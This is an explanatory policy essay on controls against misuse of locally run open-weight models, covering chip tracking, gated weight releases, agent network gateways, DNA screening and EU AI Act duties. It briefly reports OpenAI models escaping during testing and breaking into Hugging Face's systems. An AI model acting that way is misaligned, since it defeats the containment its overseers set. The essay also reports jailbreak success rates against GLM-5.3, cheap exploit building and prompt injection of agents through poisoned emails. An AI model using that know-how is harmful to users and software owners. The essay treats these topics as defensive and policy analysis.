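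In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted its limit on Ethereum mining speed for some cards. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of three higher-priced cards. Third-party mining software restored about 70% of the limited cards' full mining speed by August 2021 and all of it by May 2022, so the limit held, in part, for about 15 months. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the reason for the limit. Cards remained scarce and expensive through 2021, though they might have been scarcer without the limit.

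Nvidia had several advantages that an AI safeguard would lack. It had to detect one published algorithm, which repeatedly reads random pieces of a table several gigabytes large. Few other programs do that, so false alarms were rare. Nvidia also didn't need to judge users' intentions, because it wanted to discourage all Ethereum mining on these cards.

Language models also leave a recognisable pattern because they multiply very large tables of numbers, so a chip could perhaps slow down every program that fits the pattern. This would affect a lawyer protecting a client's records as much as a fraudster, and might also slow games and photo editors that use neural networks. Miners had a strong motive to defeat Nvidia's mining limit because halving their speed halved their income. The larger number of people who use local models for work would have a similar motive.

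### Why banknotes are easier to recognise

Colour copiers have blocked the copying of many banknotes since the 1990s. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that a copier was reacting to a pattern of small rings printed on the notes. Adobe added a banknote check to Photoshop in 2003, and users discovered it early the next year. A group of central banks had supplied the code, which Adobe said it had installed without knowing exactly how it worked.

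The check has lasted more than twenty years and annoys few people, but it hasn't stopped people from counterfeiting with home equipment. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that inkjet and laser printers had produced nearly 60% of the fake money recovered in the United States in 2013, up from less than 1% in 1995. Printers became far cheaper and better over that time, so the share might have risen faster without the check. The free image editor GIMP has also never included it.

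Central banks design their banknotes, so they can print a mark on every note and tell copier makers what to look for. A forger can leave out only so much of the design, because the copy has to resemble the original. AI developers lack these advantages because nobody can print a mark on a harmful request, and a fraudster can word the same request in many ways.

The copier also has the whole picture in front of it. A chip running a language model has only arithmetic. In simplified form, each layer of the model calculates

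y = Wx,

where W is a table of weights, x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, and y is the result. W is the same for a sonnet and a scam email, and only the numbers in x differ. The amount of work doesn't help either. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so Qwen3.6 27B needs about 54 billion operations for the next token of either text.

To judge the text, the chip would need to turn the numbers back into words and run its own guard model in hardware that is difficult to update. Even then, the guard model couldn't distinguish a programmer from a thief. Controls on copying banknotes rarely face this problem because few people have a good reason to make a full-size colour copy of one, and those who do can ask permission.

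### Location checks and licences

Current proposals for controls on AI chips concern where a chip is and how much it may compute, not the content it processes. Their main purpose is to keep advanced chips out of China.

The best known is the US Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would require companies to track chips through inspections, written statements or location signals known as pings. A ping relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay t. The distance d to the chip can then be at most

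d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer unless someone has copied its signing key.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it has since taken a step towards meeting the requirements. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to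 use Fleet Intelligence. This tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. At the time, it covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of those Nvidia has sold.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker needed to approve adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Even if it became law, the controls would arrive slowly. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a first set of measures, up from 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years,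 and the department could decide not to require them. Rehman adds that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

Licensing would go further. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie described a design called offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator. Each licence would allow a certain amount of computing. This could restrain a company that trains large models, but it is badly suited to catching misuse of a finished one. With Qwen3.6 27B, ten thousand scam emails of 500 tokens each would take

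10,000 × 500 × 54 billion = 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 37 million times as many. A limit low enough to stop the emails would also stop nearly everything else people do with the chip.

Chipmakers would run most of these controls day to day, because they write the firmware and certify the keys inside their chips. Device vendors such as Apple decide which operating systems their machines will start. Export-control authorities can make a control a condition of sale, though they can't change a chip themselves. In the United States, that authority is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Since January 2026, it has considered licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export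 policy* (2026).

### Do these proposals reach home computers?

Fleet Intelligence covers data-centre chips, but the boundary in export law is less tidy. As introduced, the Chip Security Act defined the chips it covered by their export-control category, which depends largely on performance. For chips not sold for data centres, the main threshold is a score of 4,800, calculated as

trillions of operations per second × the number of bits in each operation.

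Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 5,285. The United States restricted its sale to China in 2023, and Nvidia made a slower version for the Chinese market. The newer RTX 5090 is faster than the 4090. The fastest gaming cards could therefore fall under the Act, depending on the final definition.

Most local users would probably not notice the requirement. In the March version, it applies to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, so it would not cover a card that stays in the United States. The threshold also measures speed rather than memory, so Apple's laptops score far below 4,800 even though one with 128 gigabytes of memory can hold a larger model than an RTX 5090 can. Where a rule did apply to a gaming card, a ping would show which country the card was in but not what its owner was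 asking a model to do.

### Who controls a general-purpose computer?

Many people object to chip controls on principle, because they think owners should decide what their computers do. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, made a practical version of this argument in a 2011 talk in Berlin. He argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes, so manufacturers can only build an ordinary computer and add software that watches for forbidden programs. Owners would delete that software if they could find it, so it has to hide from them, as spyware does. In 2005 Sony BMG's music CDs secretly installed copy protection of this kind on customers' PCs, and virus writers soon used it to hide their own programs.

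In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, similarly argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that position, since customers install it as software and it reports on chips without disabling them.

Controls can also be used for purposes other than the original one. Some makers of colour laser printers had their machines add a hidden pattern of yellow dots to every page, apparently to help governments trace counterfeiters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded one of these patterns in 2005 and found that it recorded the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The same dots could also identify someone who printed a political leaflet.

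Attestation could spread in the same way. In 2023 Google engineers proposed letting websites use it to check the software on a visitor's device. Mozilla and other critics feared that websites would block people who had modified their computers, and Google dropped the plan that November.

Supporters of hardware controls can reply that these examples restrict freedom to different degrees. A hospital that agrees to attestation gives up some control over one model but can still run anything else on its server. Someone who buys an iPhone or a games console accepts a locked device, usually in return for better security or a lower price, and can buy a different one. A company that rents out ten thousand AI chips also differs from a person with a laptop, and governments already regulate exports of many other powerful machines.

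The reply works for attestation that people can refuse and for checks on data centres. It doesn't answer the objection to a compulsory limit on every consumer chip, because an owner could not avoid the limit by buying another machine. Even if it worked perfectly, such a limit would also do little about misuse for years, because it would apply only to new chips, and the cards people already own can run today's open-weight models for as long as they last.

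## Controls on downloads, network traffic and the services a model acts on

A gaming card that someone already owns will keep running open-weight models whatever chipmakers do next, but its owner still depends on other people's computers. The owner downloads the model from someone else's server, and a model used as an agent sends requests to websites and mail servers. Most serious misuse also has to reach someone else, such as a bank, a laboratory supplier or a victim's phone. The companies that run these servers and services can refuse requests, and the card's owner cannot overrule them.

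### Who gets the weights, and when

Developers usually publish weights through a model hub, a website that stores model files for download. Hugging Face is the largest. Developers cannot take weights back once downloaded, so controls at the hub mostly affect when people get a model and who gets it first.

In a staged release, the developer gives access to increasingly large groups so that it can fix early problems before releasing the weights. It might first let selected testers use the model on its servers, then paying customers, and finally let anyone download the weights.

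Gated access requires people to apply for the weights. On Hugging Face, a developer can require users to share their username and email address and accept conditions before they download a model. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time. The form identifies the first recipient but not anyone who later gets a copy from them. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network.

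A hub can also delete a model. In August 2024 the company Runway took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, but other users kept copies available on the same site. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people. Its users saved as many of these models as they could, and that July the technology news site 404 Media reported that about 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face.

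Very few people have to share a model to keep it available. Suppose 10,000 people have a copy, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reposting it after a hub removes it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reposts it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. Removal still makes the model harder to find, which matters for people who would have tried it only because it appeared in a search.

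App stores have more control over what people install on phones than model hubs have on computers. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could turn ordinary photos of people into nude ones, and the two companies removed many of them. Most iPhone owners install software only from Apple's store, so removing an app there keeps most new users from getting it, whereas a PC owner can install a program from any website.

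### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. During that training, its hacking skills "developed faster than we expected". Its score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on software, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

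Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not planned for the model to improve so much at exploiting the flaws it found.

Z.ai's launch post, quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), argued that these abilities help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks", so selected security partners would test the model first in controlled settings. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

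Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training carries over when someone downloads the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

The delay also seems not to have applied to a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Flash's weights as already public when the full model's were still to come. Anthropic's researchers later had Flash turn a known bug in the Chrome browser into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

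Z.ai released the full weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks after the launch, as it had promised, and altered copies were online within days. Anthropic published its tests on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the method. Vonk puts the computing cost of the most effective method at about $4,400, or $1,200 for a practised team.

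None of the methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. But Vonk points out that two of the three methods cannot be used on a model accessed through Anthropic's service. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of keeping weights private more than any difference in how well the two companies train refusals. Anthropic also sells a competing product, which is a reason to compare its findings with other people's.

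Those findings hold up fairly well on capability. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and never released widely. CAISI judged on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was clearly weaker than the best American models and about four months behind them. The two results are consistent, because a model four months behind the frontier should roughly match one from five months ago. A third tester, the security firm Irregular, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

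### How much time a delay buys

Two weeks leaves little time for testing and repairs. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July, 22 days later. At that pace, an evaluator who started on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 would still have been testing when the weights became public. Companies also need time to fix the flaws that early testers find. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and fully fixed only about 54% of them within the year.

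Anthropic gave defenders more time by keeping Claude Mythos Preview on its own servers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyberattack skills, which is a rough estimate of how long such a head start can last. Anthropic can restrict its own model for as long as it likes, but the head start ends when another developer publishes the weights of a model that is about as good.

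Restricting access hinders defenders outside the programme. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped during testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, which it could run without anyone's permission. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, expected GLM-5.3 to help defenders because it costs less to use.

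By early December the *GLM-5.3* page listed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. The number of people downloading the model could be lower, since one automated system can fetch the same file many times. The model has 753 billion parameters and would fill about 407 gigabytes at the compression rate Epoch AI assumed for home use, so most people who want to run it have to rent a server. The company renting it to them could check who they are.

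### What a network operator can see

A smaller model leaves far less evidence. When someone downloads Qwen3.6 27B to a laptop, their internet provider can usually tell that the laptop connected to Hugging Face and received about 15 gigabytes, but encryption hides which file it was. The owner can then run the model offline, which leaves no network traffic for a firewall to inspect. An internet provider could block model hubs, but this would stop a great deal of ordinary research and would not affect copies that people already have.

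Agents are easier to observe because they use other people's services. An agent that finds an invoice in a mailbox and pays it has to contact the mail company and the bank. The home router handles both connections and can record the addresses, the times and the amount of data. It normally can't read the contents, which are encrypted between the laptop and each service. It is also hard to tell from the router's records whether the agent or its user opened the connection.

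An employer can see more of the traffic on laptops it manages, because it can set them to trust a gateway that decrypts each connection, reads it and encrypts it again before sending it on. The gateway can block an agent's request that contains a customer list. But it can also read an employee's messages to a doctor, unless the employer exempts medical sites.

Some of an agent's actions produce no network traffic. If it deletes a folder of photographs or changes a figure in a local spreadsheet, only software on the machine can detect the change.

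### The case for enforcing an agent's limits in the network

Tran and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, argued in August 2026 that the network is the natural place to enforce rules for agents. They see this as consistent with the end-to-end argument, often summarised as "keep the network dumb", because that argument favours the endpoint only when the endpoint can do the job completely. Here the endpoint is the agent, and an attacker's hidden instructions can turn it against its user. An attacker who does this also disables any rules the agent was enforcing. An outside gateway that handles every outgoing message does not depend on the agent's judgement.

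The design by Tran and colleagues borrows from earlier work on company networks. In Ethane, a central controller held the rules and simple switches enforced them. This worked only because all traffic had to pass through a switch. Other researchers proposed networks that are "off by default", in which a computer can't contact another until it has permission. Tran and colleagues would give an agent similar permissions for each task, covering where it may send data, what kind of data and for what purpose. A trusted authority would issue these permissions, and the agent could not forge them.

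The design has two main parts. A control plane, which the company keeps out of the agents' reach, stores the rules. Each agent also has a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts everything the agent tries to do outside its own reasoning. Suppose an accounts agent wants to email a supplier about an unpaid invoice:

1. The agent asks to send the email, and the sidecar holds the request.
2. A classifier considers the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk, and chooses how to check it.
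3. If a fixed rule settles the matter, the sidecar applies it. For example, the rule might forbid any message to an address outside an approved list.
4. If the answer depends on context, a second engine examines the task, the agent's role, the user's intention and the agent's recent actions.
5. The sidecar allows the email, removes part of it, blocks it or asks a person, and records the decision.

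The checks that depend on context use an idea from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called contextual integrity. Whether it is acceptable to share a piece of information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it is and on what terms. A patient's allergy belongs in a message to a clinic, but their diagnosis does not belong in a restaurant booking. Tran and colleagues want to turn such norms into a check that runs every time data moves:

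check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)

The labels describe the kind of data, such as "medical" or "bank details". The check fails if the task's norms don't allow that kind of data to go from that sender to that recipient.

The argument is convincing for fixed rules, because a sidecar that blocks every unapproved address will stop a leak to a stranger's server even if the attacker controls everything the agent writes. It is weaker for decisions that rely on context from the agent. Tran and colleagues claim that an outside gateway leaves no part of the job to anyone else, but they also acknowledge that an attacker may manipulate this context so that the sidecar approves something it should block, which means the sidecar still depends on the endpoint for these decisions.

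"Network" describes the sidecar's location only loosely, because it intercepts file access and the agent's memory as well as internet traffic, and has to read requests before they are encrypted. In practice it would be a program beside the agent, like AgentWall. Its rules would come from a separate machine and, importantly, the agent could not change them.

The design covers what an agent sends but not what it receives, although most hijackings begin with poisoned emails and web pages. A company also has no control over data once an outside service has it. It is hard to write rules in advance that cover agents that create other agents while they work. Tran and colleagues did not build or test their reference design, so nobody knows how many leaks it would stop or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

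### When the user owns the gateway

The design depends on a company having staff to write the rules and employees who can't change them. At home, the same person owns the laptop, the sidecar, the control plane and the router, and so can change the rules.

A determined user can therefore switch the gateway off, add any address to the approved list or connect through a phone. Moving the filter from the runtime to the router does almost nothing to prevent misuse. An internet provider could run the gateway instead, but it would see only encrypted traffic unless it decrypted everything its customers did online. Decrypting it all would be a very large intrusion, and the misuse it is meant to catch mostly happens offline.

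The home gateway keeps much of its value against an outside attacker, because the owner wants it to work and the attacker controls the agent but doesn't have the router's password. If the rules allow the agent to contact only the mail company and the bank, a hidden instruction to upload files to another server fails. The attacker may still be able to send the files by email, since the agent needs email for its work. A home user who lets an agent handle money should therefore limit recipients and amounts as well as websites, preferably at the bank, where a compromised laptop cannot change the limits.

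Ordinary users are unlikely to write rules like these. An accounts department can list its suppliers, but few families could list every website an agent might need to plan a holiday. They would depend on the default settings chosen by whoever sold them the agent or the router, and on approval requests that they may soon stop reading.

### Screening DNA orders

Some services can block a harmful act without knowing whether the person used AI. Companies that specialise in making synthetic DNA are one example. A model can describe a dangerous virus, but someone who wants to build it needs physical DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from these companies.

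A company that screens its DNA orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones. If the software finds a match, a specialist examines the order and may ask who the customer is, where they work and why they need the DNA. A vaccine laboratory can explain an order that would be alarming from an anonymous buyer. The company therefore has information that a language model lacks, since the model can't confirm that a user works at a laboratory.

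American rules have relied on research funding. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with government grants to buy only from companies that screen. It initially covered sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, with the minimum due to fall to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the end of 2025 American companies still had no general legal duty to screen, although many screened voluntarily. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

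The screening software performs well when its makers keep it up to date. In October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, in a Microsoft-led group, reported in *Science* that they had tested four screening tools on more than 70,000 AI-designed variants of 72 harmful proteins. The tools missed many at first, but after updates they flagged an average of 97% of the variants most likely to still work. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which variants would work and did not make any of them, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

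Gaps in coverage are a bigger weakness of DNA screening than inaccurate software. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Good screening software does little if a buyer can choose a company that doesn't use it or doesn't follow up on its warnings. The case for making both steps a legal duty is strong, because careful companies currently pay for specialists and may lose customers to careless ones.

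Benchtop synthesisers could weaken the check further because they let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises, much as local inference lets people run a model on their own computers. The manufacturer can build screening into the machine, but must then protect that screening from the machine's owner.

### Repairing software before an attack

Attackers can't exploit a flaw once it is repaired, whichever model they use. First someone finds the flaw and reports it privately, then the maintainers write and publish a correction, called a patch, and finally everyone who runs the software installs it. Installation is the slowest step, because a hospital may have thousands of machines and can't restart all of them at once.

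Attackers can study a new patch to learn what was wrong with the old version, then attack computers that haven't installed it yet. Turning a known bug into a working attack used to take a specialist several weeks, but GLM-5.3 Flash did it for about $20. That makes a month's delay in installing a patch much more dangerous than it used to be.

The same models help find software flaws. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects. But volunteers still have to check each report and write a fix. They may not be able to keep up with a model that produces hundreds of reports a week, and flaws in software that nobody maintains will not get fixed.

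### Stopping payments and removing images

Banks can stop fraud when the money moves, whether a person or an AI model wrote the message that fooled the victim. UK Finance, a trade body, reported that British banks prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, or about 67p of every £1 that thieves tried to take. Customers still lost about £450 million to scams in which they made the payment themselves. These are harder to catch because the account holder is using their own device and may assure the bank that nothing is wrong.

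Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's and the recipient's companies each paying half. The recipient's bank therefore also has a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. Criminals are likely to turn next to payments abroad or in cryptocurrency, which the rule does not cover, and to cash, because there is no bank to stop the handover.

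For intimate images, the equivalent checkpoint is the website where someone posts them. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

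The victim doesn't have to show which model made the picture, or whether any model did. This suits local inference, because the picture carries no reliable record of the machine that produced it. But the victim has to know about the image first, and thousands of people may see it within 48 hours. A person with a local image model can also make a new picture every time a website removes an old one, and the duty to find identical copies does not cover new pictures. The law also excludes email services.

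Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that websites will remove lawful pictures, because websites have little time to check requests and the Act sets no specific penalty for false ones. This is a real risk for journalism and satire. A website could reduce the risk by restoring pictures after an appeal, but the Act doesn't require an appeals process.

### What the operators learn about people

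These checks can be useful without anyone reading prompts, but each one gives its operator some information:

| Check | Operator | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download | The developer, through a model hub | The applicant's account and email address, and which model they wanted |
| Gateway for agents | An employer, or the owner of a home network | The agent's requests, often including their contents |
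| DNA screening | The synthesis company | The customer's identity and the sequence they ordered |
| Software patches | The software's maintainers | Sometimes which version a machine runs |
| Payment checks | The banks at both ends | Who paid whom, how much and from which device |
| Image removal | The website that hosts the image | The victim's contact details and which image shows them |

Banks and DNA companies need most of the information used in screening for their ordinary work, so screening adds fairly little intrusion. A gateway that decrypts traffic is much more intrusive because it collects information on everything people do online, nearly all of it harmless. Better design can reduce the intrusion in some cases. SecureDNA, a free screening service, uses encryption so its servers can check a DNA order without being able to read it. StopNCII, a British service for victims of intimate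 image abuse, calculates a hash of the picture on the victim's device and sends only the hash to websites, which can then block matching uploads.

### Harms that never reach a checkpoint

None of these checks apply when a model gives someone a wrong drug dose or encourages self-harm, or when months of flattery from a companion model persuade someone to stop seeing their friends. A doctor may be the first outsider to learn of the harm.

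Other harms affect someone besides the user but still don't pass through any point where a control would be useful. Someone can make sexual images of a colleague and keep them on a disk, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply because it covers publishing and threats to publish, not making. An abusive partner can use a local model to search years of copied messages for signs of an affair. A landlord can use one to rank applicants by guessing their ethnicity from their names, and the rejection emails will give applicants no sign of it.

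Propaganda passes through services run by other companies, but those companies often can't identify it. A social media company can find a thousand accounts controlled by one person because the accounts behave alike. It has much less evidence when one real person posts three well-written but misleading articles a week. The company could try to judge whether each article is true, but it would then be judging the truth of what everyone on its site writes.

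## Who has authority over each layer

A safeguard needs someone who can operate it, someone a government can order to operate it, and someone who is responsible for the harm if it fails. The provider of a hosted model usually fills all three roles, but with a local model the roles often fall to different people, and sometimes one is left unfilled.

| Layer | Who can operate the control | Whom a government can order | Who answers when it fails |
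|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer until release, then whoever holds a copy | The developer, if it has staff, sales or assets in the country | The developer, for skipping required tests or reports; seldom for one user's misuse |
| Runtime | The machine's owner; maintainers choose the defaults | Companies that sell apps; volunteers only with difficulty | The company that sold the app; usually nobody for free software |
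| Operating system | Apple, Google or Microsoft | The same companies, wherever they sell devices or software | The vendor, where a law names it, as California's age-signal law does |
| Device hardware | The chipmaker and the device vendor | Chipmakers and exporters | The exporter, if a chip goes to a forbidden buyer |
| Network and outside services | The model hub, bank, DNA company or website | The same companies | The service, where a law makes it pay or remove something |

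A regulator can order a developer to strengthen a model's refusals, but the order won't change copies that people already have. The machine's owner controls the runtime, but private owners have very few legal obligations. Governments have more control over operating systems, chips and outside services because a few large companies make or run them.

### What the EU asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the most detailed rules for developers. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, such as an app that uses the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Models with about a billion parameters typically reach that level. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop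 it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the weights for download counts as putting the model on the market.

Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

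The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Some of these duties make little sense for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and the provider cannot track incidents on users' own machines. Testing before release is the duty most likely to help local users.

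A developer that publishes its model under a free licence can skip the documentation and the EU representative, but not the copyright policy or the training summary. This exemption never covers models with systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must let anyone use, change and share the model without charge, and publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence requires some large businesses to sign a separate agreement.

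Most models that fit on a home computer probably stay below the systemic-risk threshold. Engineers usually estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The largest model that fits on Epoch AI's gaming card has about 40 billion parameters, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 42 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities match those of the most advanced ones, but models for a single card usually trail the frontier by months.

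The exemption therefore covers many of the models people run at home. A developer in China may not even have a representative in the EU for regulators to contact.

### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines on the Act, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, they have to document only their own changes and the data they added. Without this threshold, the Act could have made everyone who fine-tunes a model responsible for the result.

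Developers often keep the original model's training compute secret, so the guidelines include a fallback threshold. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that this threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals. By the same estimate, this takes

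6 × 27 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The lower fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 20,000 times as much, so the person who strips out the safeguards would fall far short of qualifying as a provider.

The Commission wants small firms to adapt models without a heavy legal burden, which is sensible for most fine-tuning. A shop that teaches a model its house style should not have to file documents with EU regulators. But computing power is a poor measure of how much someone has changed a model's behaviour. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge have seen institutions fine-tune open-weight models with fairly little data and quickly change what the models could do.

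A lower threshold would cover the shop as well as the person removing safeguards. The EU could instead ask whether a change removes a safeguard that the original developer documented. That would identify the right modifications, but regulators would still have to find the people who made them, many of whom publish altered models under pseudonyms. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret it differently.

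### The 2026 ban on systems that make sexual images

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, adding bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

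A provider breaks the rules if it designs a system for this purpose. It also breaks them if three things are true: the system's design makes such images a foreseeable and repeatable result, users can get them without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The provider of an image app whose filter users can switch off in the settings would probably be breaking the rules. The answer is less clear for a model that someone must retrain before it can produce such images.

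In April, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued that open-source providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly reflects this position. According to its introduction, which mentions open-source releases, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system. The text also lists acceptable safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. Of these four, only data cleaning and refusal training still apply when someone downloads the weights.

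The bans apply to AI systems, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights may argue that it released a model and the user assembled the system. Courts have not yet settled this. The bans also leave a gap for private users. A marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that the duties of people who use AI systems still do not apply to purely personal, non-professional activity. The company that sells a "nudify" app therefore breaks the Act, but a customer who uses it at home apparently does not. That leaves the customer to criminal law, which often punishes sharing such pictures of adults but not making them.

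### Enforcement against a developer abroad

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, test a model and require the provider to reduce risks. According to the Commission, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers apply wherever the provider is based, and providers can be fined for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

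The AI Office has started gently, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It can also negotiate with a provider before giving orders and make the provider's promises legally binding (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Its small staff may make negotiation attractive, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

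A fine matters to a company that sells in Europe. If a company only gives away model weights from abroad, the EU may have nothing to seize, and a recall would not delete the copies people already have. Italy's data protection authority faced a similar limit in January 2025, when it ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but Italians could still download its weights from Hugging Face. Those downloads did little harm to privacy, because a local copy sends nothing to China. If the regulator had been worried about dangerous answers, the order would not have solved the problem, because people could still run the model themselves.

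Authority is also split within the EU. Under the July amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. If a French start-up builds an app on Alibaba's Qwen, the French authorities normally supervise the app and the AI Office supervises the model. Neither supervises a person who downloads Qwen and talks to it through llama.cpp.

### American and Chinese rules

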